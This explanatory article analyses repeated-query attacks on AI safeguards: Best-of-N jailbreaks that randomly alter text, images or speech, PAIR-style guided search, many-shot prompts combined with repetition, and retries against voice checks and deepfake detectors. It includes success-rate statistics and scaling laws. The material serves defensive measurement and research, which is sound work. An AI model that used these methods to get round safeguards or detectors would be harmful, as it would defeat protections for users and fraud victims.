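# Repeated-query attacks on single defences in generative AI

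## What is a repeated-query attack, and which defences does it threaten?

A repeated-query attack tries to get past an automated check by submitting inputs over and over until one gets through. The check might be the safety training that makes a chatbot refuse certain requests, the software a bank uses to verify a caller's voice, or a program that flags fake video.

A check that stops 99 attempts in 100 protects well against a person who tries once and gives up, but that figure alone doesn't show how well it protects against someone who can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts bring the chance of at least one success to about 60%, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates. But the check might instead block 99 kinds of request every time and pass the hundredth kind every time, in which case repeating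 a blocked kind of request gains nothing. Or each rejection may reveal something about what would pass, so that later attempts have more than a 1% chance.

### Attempts, budgets and success rates

An attempt is one submission to a defended system, ending in success or failure for the attacker. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks an attempt on a language model into three steps. An attacker writes a prompt, the model produces a response, and a judge marks the response 1 if the defence failed and 0 if it held. Chance can affect every step. The attacker may vary the wording. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another. A judge that is itself a language model may mark the same response differently each time.

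The attempt budget, N, is the number of attempts the attacker has the resources to make, or the defender permits, on one target. A target is whatever the attacker wants to get through, such as one forbidden request, one bank account or one fake clip. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt on a given target gets through. It can vary widely between targets, since a model may refuse one request almost every time and another only half the time.

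Researchers test many targets and summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR). ASR@1 is the share of targets on which a single attempt succeeds, and "ASR" with no suffix usually means ASR@1. ASR@N is the share of targets on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than the share of attempts that succeed. For example, if a tester sends each of 50 requests 100 times, and each request gets exactly one harmful answer, ASR@100 is 100%, although the model refused 99% of the time.

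Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Later models do much better, but repeated attempts still raise the success rate. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives a rate of 3.1% for one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.0% within 15. The rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, lower than Sol's after one.

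Counting a target as broken after one success makes sense when an attacker needs only one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, under which a target counts only if every attempt on it succeeds, so the score falls as the number of attempts, N, grows. That is a sensible way to measure an attack's reliability, but it is the wrong measure for a defender who fears a single leaked answer, because an attack that succeeds once in 100 attempts would score zero.

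An experiment also needs an evaluator to decide whether an attack has succeeded. The evaluator can be a person, a rule or another model, and the choice can change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to Vicuna, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Under a simple rule that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded 50 times out of 50. When the researchers read the 50 final responses, which a separate scoring model had picked out, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

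### Chance and information

Trying again can help through chance alone. A person who rolls a die ten times has about an 84% chance of getting at least one six, though the early rolls do nothing to improve the later ones. A fresh retry is an attempt that, like each of these rolls, uses nothing learned from earlier attempts.

Repeated queries can also help by giving the attacker information. An attacker who uses earlier answers to choose each new attempt is carrying out a guided search, which can take far fewer attempts than blind guessing. For example, someone looking for a secret number between 1 and 1,000 needs about 500 guesses on average if the only answers are "right" and "wrong", but at most ten if each wrong guess is answered with "higher" or "lower".

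Nguyen and colleagues tried both on language models. In one experiment, they sent Meta's Llama 2 each request 100 times without changing it. In another, they used PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites the prompt and a second grades the responses, so that each rewrite builds on earlier attempts.

Repeating a query is useful only if something varies between attempts. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A voice check or deepfake detector typically returns the same verdict on the same file, so the attacker has to submit a new recording or a newly generated clip each time.

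A guided search depends instead on feedback, meaning what the system reveals after an attempt. There are three levels:

- No feedback. The attacker never learns how the attempt went and can only make fresh retries.
- Accept or reject. The attacker learns whether the attempt passed, but a near miss looks the same as a hopeless one.
- A score. The attacker sees a number, such as the check's confidence that a clip is fake, and can tell whether a small change helped long before anything gets through.

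Most of the attacks that matter here assume black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls such attacks the most practical kind because they require only the interface that ordinary users already have. White-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, serve mainly to test it against a worst case. The taxonomy divides black-box attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, by the feedback the attacker receives. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence, while decision-based attacks use only its final label, which makes the search harder but still possible. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically take fewer than 1,000 queries.

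Security engineers call a system that leaks answers of this sort an oracle. An automated search can often succeed even when those answers are only weakly correlated with the truth.

A chatbot's reply fits the three levels only loosely. It contains no score, but a refusal written in sentences gives the attacker more information than a bare "no", and the attacker can grade it privately, as PAIR does. So a developer who publishes no scores may still be giving attackers something close to a score.

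Hiding the score slows a search that uses it as a guide, but has no effect on fresh retries that rely on chance. Limiting the number of attempts works against both, provided the defender can tell which attempts are part of the same attack.

### Defences that guard a generative model

A generative model produces text, images, sound or video on request. Its developer can train it to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training, or place filters around it. An input filter screens a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens the response before it reaches the user. If one of these methods alone decides the outcome, it is a single-method defence, and an attacker has to get past it only once to succeed.

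Attacks on these defences take two main forms. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, meant to redirect what the model does. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection more broadly, to include instructions that a user types in, and call the hidden kind "indirect". The hidden kind matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' exposure to the outside material that agents process, such as emails, documents and code repositories.

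In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The attack succeeds if a response actually contains the withheld material. Retrying can take as little effort as pressing "regenerate" or rewording the question, and the attacker gets plenty of feedback from reading every reply.

With an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attack succeeds when the agent does something the attacker wanted, such as forwarding a private file. To retry, the attacker has to plant another message or web page, and may never find out whether an agent read it. The attacker is therefore often limited to fresh retries on the live target, but can rehearse beforehand on a personal account with the same model.

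Models vary widely in how well they withstand repeated attacks. On Gray Swan's public tracker, attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a better result in a narrower setting, with no successful attacks across 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser. That figure comes from Anthropic's documentation and applies to Anthropic's own software. Schneier, who thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Repeated attempts therefore seriously threaten some of these defences but, at the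 numbers of attempts tested so far, threaten others only modestly.

### Defences that guard against generated material

Other defences try to catch synthetic speech and images when they reach people who had no part in making them. Voice verification compares a caller's speech with a stored voiceprint, a numerical summary of how the account holder sounds, and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. A deepfake detector is a classifier that estimates whether a recording, picture or video is synthetic. A watermark detector looks for a faint signal that a developer has built into everything its generator produces.

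The attack succeeds here when the defence mistakes one kind of item for another. The voice check accepts a cloned voice as the customer's, the deepfake detector labels a fake as genuine, or the watermark detector finds no watermark in a machine-generated item.

A fresh retry usually means regenerating the item until it passes. A speech generator that uses some randomness produces a slightly different recording each time it reads the same sentence in the same cloned voice. One of those recordings may pass the threshold test even if the others fail, and the attacker loses nothing by discarding the failures. The defender cannot turn this randomness off because it comes from the attacker's own generator, whereas with a chatbot it comes from the defended system.

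The guided version of the attack alters one item step by step instead of sampling new ones. It produces an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The term comes from research on image classifiers but also applies to other kinds of input.

Persistent attacks outside the laboratory can be cruder than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe the case of ID.me, whose face recognition service several US states used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Some people wore masks, some used deepfakes, and some held up pictures or videos of somebody else. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or how many came from people trying again, but it does show how many attempts one check may face when there is money to be gained. Attackers also don't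 always need sophisticated methods. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which Vassilev and colleagues also describe, the evasive pages that researchers found among real submissions relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

Defenders also differ in how much of an attack they can see. A bank receives every call to its own voice check, so it can at least count the failures. But if anyone can download a detector, an attacker can run thousands of versions of a clip through a private copy and publish only the one that passes. A platform that later scans the clip with the same detector sees only the successful attempt.

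## How quickly does a small failure rate add up over many attempts?

An attacker who can retry unnoticed is limited mainly by the number of attempts that success takes, and that number depends on the per-attempt success rate, p. Suppose p is the same on every attempt, whatever happened on the earlier ones. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and N all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker wins unless every attempt fails, so

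P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% when (1 − p)^N = 1/2, which gives N = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p). For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, so an even chance takes about 0.69/p attempts. At p = 1%, that is 69 attempts, which is consistent with the 60% chance after 90 attempts mentioned earlier. A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

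| Per-attempt success rate (p) | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each row is about ten times the one above it. Cutting a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% may take a developer a great deal of work, and the attacker then needs about ten times as many attempts. That may not be much of an obstacle if a script makes the attempts.

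An evaluator's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a model that never fails will appear to have failed on about 60% of targets after 90 attempts each. Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking the worst of many responses can amplify such false positives. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two automated judges score the same responses from small open-weight models. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. If every target had the same failure rate per attempt, the chance of at least one flagged response would reach 50% after 16 attempts with the first judge and 231 with the second. A blind human audit found real harm in 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge and 79% of those flagged by the second.

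### When the formula fails

The formula needs attempts to be independent, and it needs p to stay fixed and above zero. All of these conditions can fail.

A deterministic system gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so repeats are not independent attempts and N should count only the different inputs. Language models are nearly deterministic if they always pick the most likely next word. A model tested this way may seem immune to repeated attempts but fail under them in normal use. Nguyen and colleagues kept the randomness setting of their models at the software's default, because a fully deterministic setup would have hidden the variation that ordinary users get.

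If p is exactly zero, no number of attempts will help, but nobody can establish that p is zero by trying. A target with p = 0.1% has about a 90% chance of withstanding 100 attempts, but it is almost certain to fail within 10,000. For zero successes in 100 independent trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for p runs up to 3.6%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives the same upper bound for results with no successes, whereas a cruder statistical method would have put the whole interval at zero. Treating "no successes so far" as p = 0 is one reason plugging observed rates straight into the formula understates the success of longer attacks, as Feng and colleagues found.

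Attempts can also tend to succeed or fail together without being identical. For example, a fraudster might clone a voice from one short recording and generate 90 clips with it. Suppose the clone has a 10% chance of being good, each clip from a good clone passes 10% of the time, and clips from a bad clone never pass. Any single clip then has a 1% chance of passing, as before. But the chance that at least one of the 90 passes is only about 10%, instead of the 60% it would be if the clips were independent, because there is a 90% chance that the clone is bad and every clip fails.

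Biroli's experiments used many random alterations of each harmful prompt and sampled up to 300 responses to each altered version. The same alteration affects every response to a given version, so beyond a certain point, sampling more of them brings diminishing returns.

If a hidden circumstance fixes p for a whole series of attempts, and p could take more than one value, the attacker is less likely to succeed at least once than with independent attempts that have the same average p. The chance that all N attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)^N over the possible values of p. For any N above 1, that average is larger than (1 − average p)^N, because the curve (1 − p)^N bends upwards.

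The formula describes only fresh retries on a single target. Sometimes p changes during an attack because the defender patches the weakness or the attacker uses a guided search.

### Why the average over many targets falls more slowly

ASR@N is an average over targets that differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For any one target, the chance that all attempts so far have failed shrinks exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Because p varies between targets, the share of unbroken targets in a whole benchmark need not shrink exponentially.

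Two groups of researchers found that it usually shrinks much more slowly. Brown and colleagues, in a paper called *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models many attempts at mathematics problems, where a success is welcome. Hughes and colleagues ran the Best-of-N jailbreaking experiments, which gave attackers many attempts at harmful requests. Both groups found a power law:

−log(average success rate after N attempts) ≈ a · N^(−b),

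where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Once most targets have fallen, the left-hand side is close to the share still standing, because −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small.

If the surviving share falls exponentially with p = 1%, every 69 additional attempts halve it. If it follows a power law with b = 0.5, the attacker has to quadruple the total number of attempts for each halving.

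Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the two patterns can both be true. They reanalysed both earlier groups' data, looking at each target separately. One dataset covered the Pythia family of open models on 128 mathematics problems. The other covered versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. The failure rate fell exponentially on every individual problem and request, as the formula predicts, so the power law had to come from how success rates vary between targets.

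Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across targets and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average p is 50%, and the average of (1 − p)^N, the chance that a target withstands N attempts, is exactly 1/(N + 1). After 99 attempts, 1% of the targets remain unbroken. If every target had p = 50%, each would have a chance of roughly 10^(−30) of withstanding 99 attempts.

After N attempts, the attack has succeeded against nearly all targets whose per-attempt success rate, p, is well above 1/N, and almost none of those with p well below it. The share of targets not yet broken is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N, and how fast it shrinks as N grows depends on how densely the values of p are concentrated near zero.

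Schaeffer and colleagues made this precise with two theorems. The density of success rates, f(p), is the curve for which the area underneath between two values of p is the share of targets with success rates in that range.

- Suppose that f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1) near p = 0, for some positive C and b. Then −log(ASR@N) ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b) for large N.
- Suppose instead that −log(ASR@N) ≈ A · N^(−b) for large N. Then f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1) near p = 0.

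Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of success rates behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero. The second theorem also requires that the density be continuous near zero, without wild oscillations, and that there be no lump of targets at exactly p = 0.

The rough rule about 1/N gives nearly the same result. If f(p) = C · p^(b−1), the share of targets with p below 1/N is (C/b) · N^(−b). The exponent is correct, and for b between 0 and 1 the constant is at most about 13% too large.

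When b = 1, the density is flat near zero, as in the example with evenly spread rates. When b is below 1, the density rises steeply as the success rate approaches zero, so there are many hard targets and the average moves slowly. If every target's success rate is above some fixed floor, however low, the power law disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the surviving share then falls exponentially once N is large.

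For the text jailbreaks, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini, both models from 2024. To halve the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, an attacker would need about 15 times as many attempts at the lower exponent and about four times as many at the higher one.

Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was an exception, because its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that all 159 requests succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline. The theorems imply an exponential curve when a model is uniformly weak, as this one was.

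The jailbreak half of this evidence warrants caution. Its attempts weren't fully independent, because the experimenters drew them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but regard it as a minor correction. The theorems also concern p close to zero, and 10,000 attempts can't resolve success rates much below 1 in 10,000. Finally, it isn't obvious why success rates should have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that people design benchmarks to contain a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If so, the exponent partly reflects the benchmark, and a different list of requests could give a different exponent.

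### A worked case: Beta-distributed success rates

Feng and colleagues assume that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(α, β) is whatever constant makes the total area 1. Near zero the factor with β is almost 1, so the density behaves like p^(α−1), and the first theorem gives a power law with exponent α.

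With this distribution it is also easy to calculate the exact answer. To find the surviving share, multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and integrate over p. The multiplication only changes the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another constant of the same type:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

For large N the last bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves

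1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

A larger α therefore means a faster attack. (Feng and colleagues at one point write that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values used in a simulation, the average success rate is α/(α + β) = 0.4/4.4, so ASR@1 is about 9%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. At N = 100, N^(−0.4) is about 0.158, so the surviving share is about 0.27 and ASR@100 is 73%, or 74% with the exact expression. At N = 1,000, the surviving share is about 0.107, so ASR@1000 is 89%. The table compares these results with a benchmark in which every target has the same 9.1% success rate.

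| Attempts per target | ASR, unequal targets (α = 0.4, β = 4) | ASR, all targets at p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

These two benchmarks look the same when each target is attacked only once. After 100 attempts per target, about a quarter of the targets with unequal failure rates remain unbroken, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 of those with equal rates.

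Few of the unequal targets have a success rate close to the 9% average. About 15% of them have rates above 20%, and each of those has at least an 89% chance of being breached within ten attempts. Half of the targets have rates below 4%. Rates are below 0.1% for 12% of all targets, and each of those has at least a 90% chance of withstanding 100 attempts.

This also explains why the attack slows down. Every failure is evidence that the target is one of the hard ones. Under the Beta distribution, the next attempt on a target that has resisted N attempts succeeds with an average probability of α/(α + β + N). Here that is 9.1% at the start, 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The average falls because the easier targets tend to drop out first, even though each remaining target is only as hard as it was at the start.

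### Do real targets follow the curve?

Real success rates don't always fit a Beta distribution. In the experiments of *Depth, Not Breadth*, a large share of harmful requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. A Beta distribution doesn't put any share of requests at exactly zero, so the study had to add a separate group with a success rate of zero. With such a group, ASR@N levels off below 100% however many attempts the attacker makes. Even the remaining requests fitted badly, since some succeeded on nearly every attempt while a long tail of others succeeded only rarely.

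Biroli's more basic objection is that there is no fixed exponent. In this account, p has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Very small success rates are then rarer than under any power law, and the exponent keeps growing as the attack continues. In runs of 10,000 attempts per prompt, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of settling. It rose under both the lenient and the strict judge.

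Making ten times as many attempts leaves 40% of the surviving targets unbroken if the exponent is 0.4, but only 1% if it is 2. A defender who fits a fixed power law to the first hundred attempts could therefore badly underestimate how many targets a long attack will break.

Biroli's results are newer than those of Schaeffer and colleagues and test the disputed region more directly, but they come from open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the runs also added random noise inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do, although a check with altered characters in the prompt supported the same structure. Both sets of results are consistent with the two theorems, which only connect a distribution to a curve. The disagreement is about which distribution real targets have, which may differ between models and lists of requests.

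The number of prompts in a benchmark also affects how the average changes over repeated attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical study, describes a switch from power-law to exponential behaviour. Biroli thinks the switch seen in benchmark data occurs because the benchmark is finite. Eventually, practically only the hardest of its 400 prompts is left, and the average then follows that prompt's own exponential. To test this, Biroli drew random subsets of the prompts. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest prompt dominated the average, which happened later in larger subsets.

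The same effect may have contributed to the Llama 3 8B exception. A longer list of requests might have included some that the model almost never answered, which would have slowed the average down. Under the stricter judging rules in Biroli's experiments, as many as 43 of the 400 prompts never succeeded, and nobody knows whether p for those prompts is zero or just very small.

### What inequality does for attacker and defender

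Regardless of the curve, for a given average p and more than one attempt per target, the attacker breaks the most targets when all of them are equally hard. Any variation in difficulty lowers ASR@N, for the same reason that shared luck does. But the weak targets still break early. In the worked case, ten attempts per target break 41% of targets, though the first attempt on a target succeeds on average only one time in eleven.

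The shape of the distribution can change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The first used a model trained to write adversarial text, and the second only made random changes to the letters of the request. The first had the higher success rate on a single attempt (ASR@1), but the second had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on about 93% of requests, against 75% for the trained model.

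Biroli therefore advises defenders that, if the typical level of protection stays the same, a model whose protection varies widely between requests does worse against short attacks but better against very long ones, which get stuck on a few extremely hard requests. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the weakly protected requests would give away, and it would be a bad one if those requests were also the most harmful.

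How quickly a small failure rate adds up also depends on whether the attacker needs one particular target. The slow decline in the worked case applies to someone who keeps attacking the same targets. Suppose instead that each target is a different bank account, and a thief who would be happy with any of them tries each of 100 accounts once. If the accounts have the success rates of the worked case and the attempts are independent, the thief gets into nine accounts on average. The chance of getting into at least one is then 99.99%, the same as if all the accounts were equally hard to get into.

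## What happens when a language model is asked again and again?

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested what happens when someone repeatedly sends a chatbot the same harmful request in slightly different forms. Their program randomly changed surface features of the request, such as its lettering, while keeping it intelligible. It sent the altered request to the model, had the response graded, and tried again with new random changes until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. No attempt used information from earlier ones, and the method needed only black-box access to the model.

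Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each. GPT-4o evaluated the responses, and people checked every one it flagged. A response counted as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete. That is a lenient standard, although they describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

| Model | Text, up to 10,000 attempts | Images, up to 7,200 attempts | Speech, up to 7,200 attempts |
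|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A tester who asked only once would not have seen this. A single unaltered request got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time (one request in 159) and never from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Most of these successes took far fewer than 10,000 attempts. After 100 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 100-attempt run against GPT-4o cost about $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. For the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of eventual successes came within the first 100 attempts, as one would expect if some requests are much easier than others. Successes against the Gemini models came more slowly, with 22% to 30% in the first 100 attempts.

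Models that reason at length before answering resisted somewhat better. In a discussion after publication, the researchers reported an attack success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts for OpenAI's o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini, though they had checked the o1-mini successes only quickly. The conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) adds o1 to the list of systems that the method gets past.

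### Images and speech

For models that accept pictures, the researchers wrote each request into an image and varied features such as the font and background. For models that accept speech, they recorded people reading the requests aloud and varied qualities such as speed and pitch.

Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model. With 7,200 attempts of each kind, GPT-4o complied with 87% of requests in text and 56% in images. Speech attacks were not consistently weaker than text attacks, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro their success rate was 10 percentage points higher. A developer who adds speech to a chatbot therefore can't assume that speech input is as well protected as text input, and an attacker can choose whichever is weaker.

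Hughes and colleagues also tried many other ways of attacking the speech models, most of which failed. The method that worked was random variation, which uses no knowledge of how the model works.

### Where the luck comes from

The researchers ran the attack again with the models' own randomness set to zero, to separate its effect from that of the random changes to the request. The success rate for text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So a developer can't stop the attack by making the model deterministic, because the attacker still varies each request. Much of the attack's success comes from this variation. Sending the same request unchanged up to 500 times, with the models' randomness left on, was far less successful.

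The prompts that succeed usually don't work reliably, either. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts another 100 times each, with randomness on, the models gave harmful answers on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. They found no significant relationship between the kind of change that worked and the content of the request. A developer who blocks successful prompts one by one would therefore leave a very large number of others that could also succeed by chance.

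Luck had much less to do with which requests were hard. When the researchers ranked the 159 requests by the number of attempts each had needed, the rank correlations between models were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The unequal success rates behind the power law therefore depend partly on the requests themselves. This supports what Schaeffer and colleagues suspected, that the exponent depends on how people put a benchmark together.

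### How well the power law held

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b) to their results for each model. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, but the coefficient a varied a lot.

They then tested whether the curve could predict a longer attack by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the success rate at the end of the run. For text, the forecasts for 10,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The forecasts for 7,200 attempts were off by an average of 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. This is accurate enough to be useful to a tester who can make only a tenth of the attempts that an attacker might make.

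However, the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, and GPT-4o's curve bent away from the power law in the attacker's favour. An exponent that grows during the attack, as Biroli proposes, would produce errors in this direction. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off, but Hughes and colleagues attribute that to false alarms by the evaluator. A run stopped at the first flagged response, so if a person later overruled the flag, the request counted as unbroken even though its remaining attempts were never made.

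Hughes and colleagues suggest that, if these trends continue, the method may eventually succeed on any request. The data can't establish that, because some of the requests that still failed after 10,000 attempts may have a success rate of zero.

### Lowering the curve or changing its slope

A defence can improve a power-law curve in two ways, which differ greatly in how much they help. The first is to raise a and leave b unchanged. The attacker can then reach the old success rate by making (new a / old a)^(1/b) times as many attempts. With b = 0.4, doubling a multiplies the attempts needed by 2^2.5, or nearly six. This multiple is the same for short and long attacks, so an attacker with a script can just make the extra attempts.

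Now suppose the defence leaves a unchanged and lowers b from 0.4 to 0.2. The attacker then needs N^2 attempts to reach the success rate that N attempts gave before. A success rate that used to take 100 attempts now takes 10,000, and one that used to take 1,000 now takes a million.

After publication, a reader asked the researchers whether any defence changes the exponent, having heard that defences against many-shot jailbreaking only lower its curve. (That attack fills the model's context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.) The researchers replied that circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful output, seemed to change the slope a little. After 10,000 attempts, a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking had complied with 52% of requests, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size.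 The researchers also expected filters on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, but they hadn't tested that yet.

The evidence on circuit breaking is thin. It comes from one pair of models, and the ordinary Llama 3 8B is a poor baseline for comparing slopes because its failure rate fell faster than any power law. Circuit breaking also changed which requests were hard, which is better evidence that it does something different. The circuit-broken model's difficulty ranking correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with those of other models.

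Biroli's log-normal model separates the two effects without assuming a power law. If a defence divides every request's success rate by the same factor, the attacker needs about that many times as many attempts to get the same result. A defence changes the shape of the curve only if it changes how widely the success rates are spread.

Biroli fitted this model to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the fit, the median success rate fell from about 49% per attempt to 1.2%, but success rates also varied more between requests. About two-thirds of requests had success rates within a factor of 1.4 of the median before the training, and within a factor of 5.8 after it. If that is typical, ordinary safety training makes protection both stronger and more uneven. The comparison is imperfect because Biroli set the strength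 of the random alterations separately for each version.

Attackers can also reduce the number of attempts they need by combining repeated queries with another technique. Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot text in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then varied the whole prompt at random. The text alone had succeeded on 6.3% of requests. The repeated attack reached a 74% success rate after 274 attempts with the text, compared with about 6,000 without it.

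### Fifteen attempts against the models of 2026

The most detailed recent figures on repeated attempts are in the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and they concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They come from a benchmark built by Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and several developers, which follows on from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. In its 28 scenarios, attackers use hidden instructions to try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. Human competitors wrote the attacks, and the benchmark keeps 1,130 that transferred well between models. Each attempt uses one of these ready-made attacks, which is likely to be much stronger than a random respelling.

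The last column of the table shows 1 − (1 − p)^15, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed if every attempt on every scenario had the same independent chance p of success.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

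Other Anthropic models also scored low within 15 attempts, at 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public interfaces that may include such safeguards, so the set-up doesn't obviously favour Claude.

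Anthropic defines the 15-attempt figure as the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, but gives no formula. One natural way to calculate it is to run every attack, work out the chance for each scenario that 15 randomly drawn attacks include at least one that works, and average those chances across scenarios. This would give an ASR@15 in the usual sense.

All three models did better over 15 attempts than the simple formula predicts, most likely because the scenarios differ in difficulty. If Opus 5 were immune in 27 scenarios and failed 5.6% of the time in the remaining one, its average failure rate on a single attempt would be 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, it would have a 58% chance of failing at least once in the weak scenario, which averages out to 2.1% across all 28 scenarios, close to the published 2.0%.

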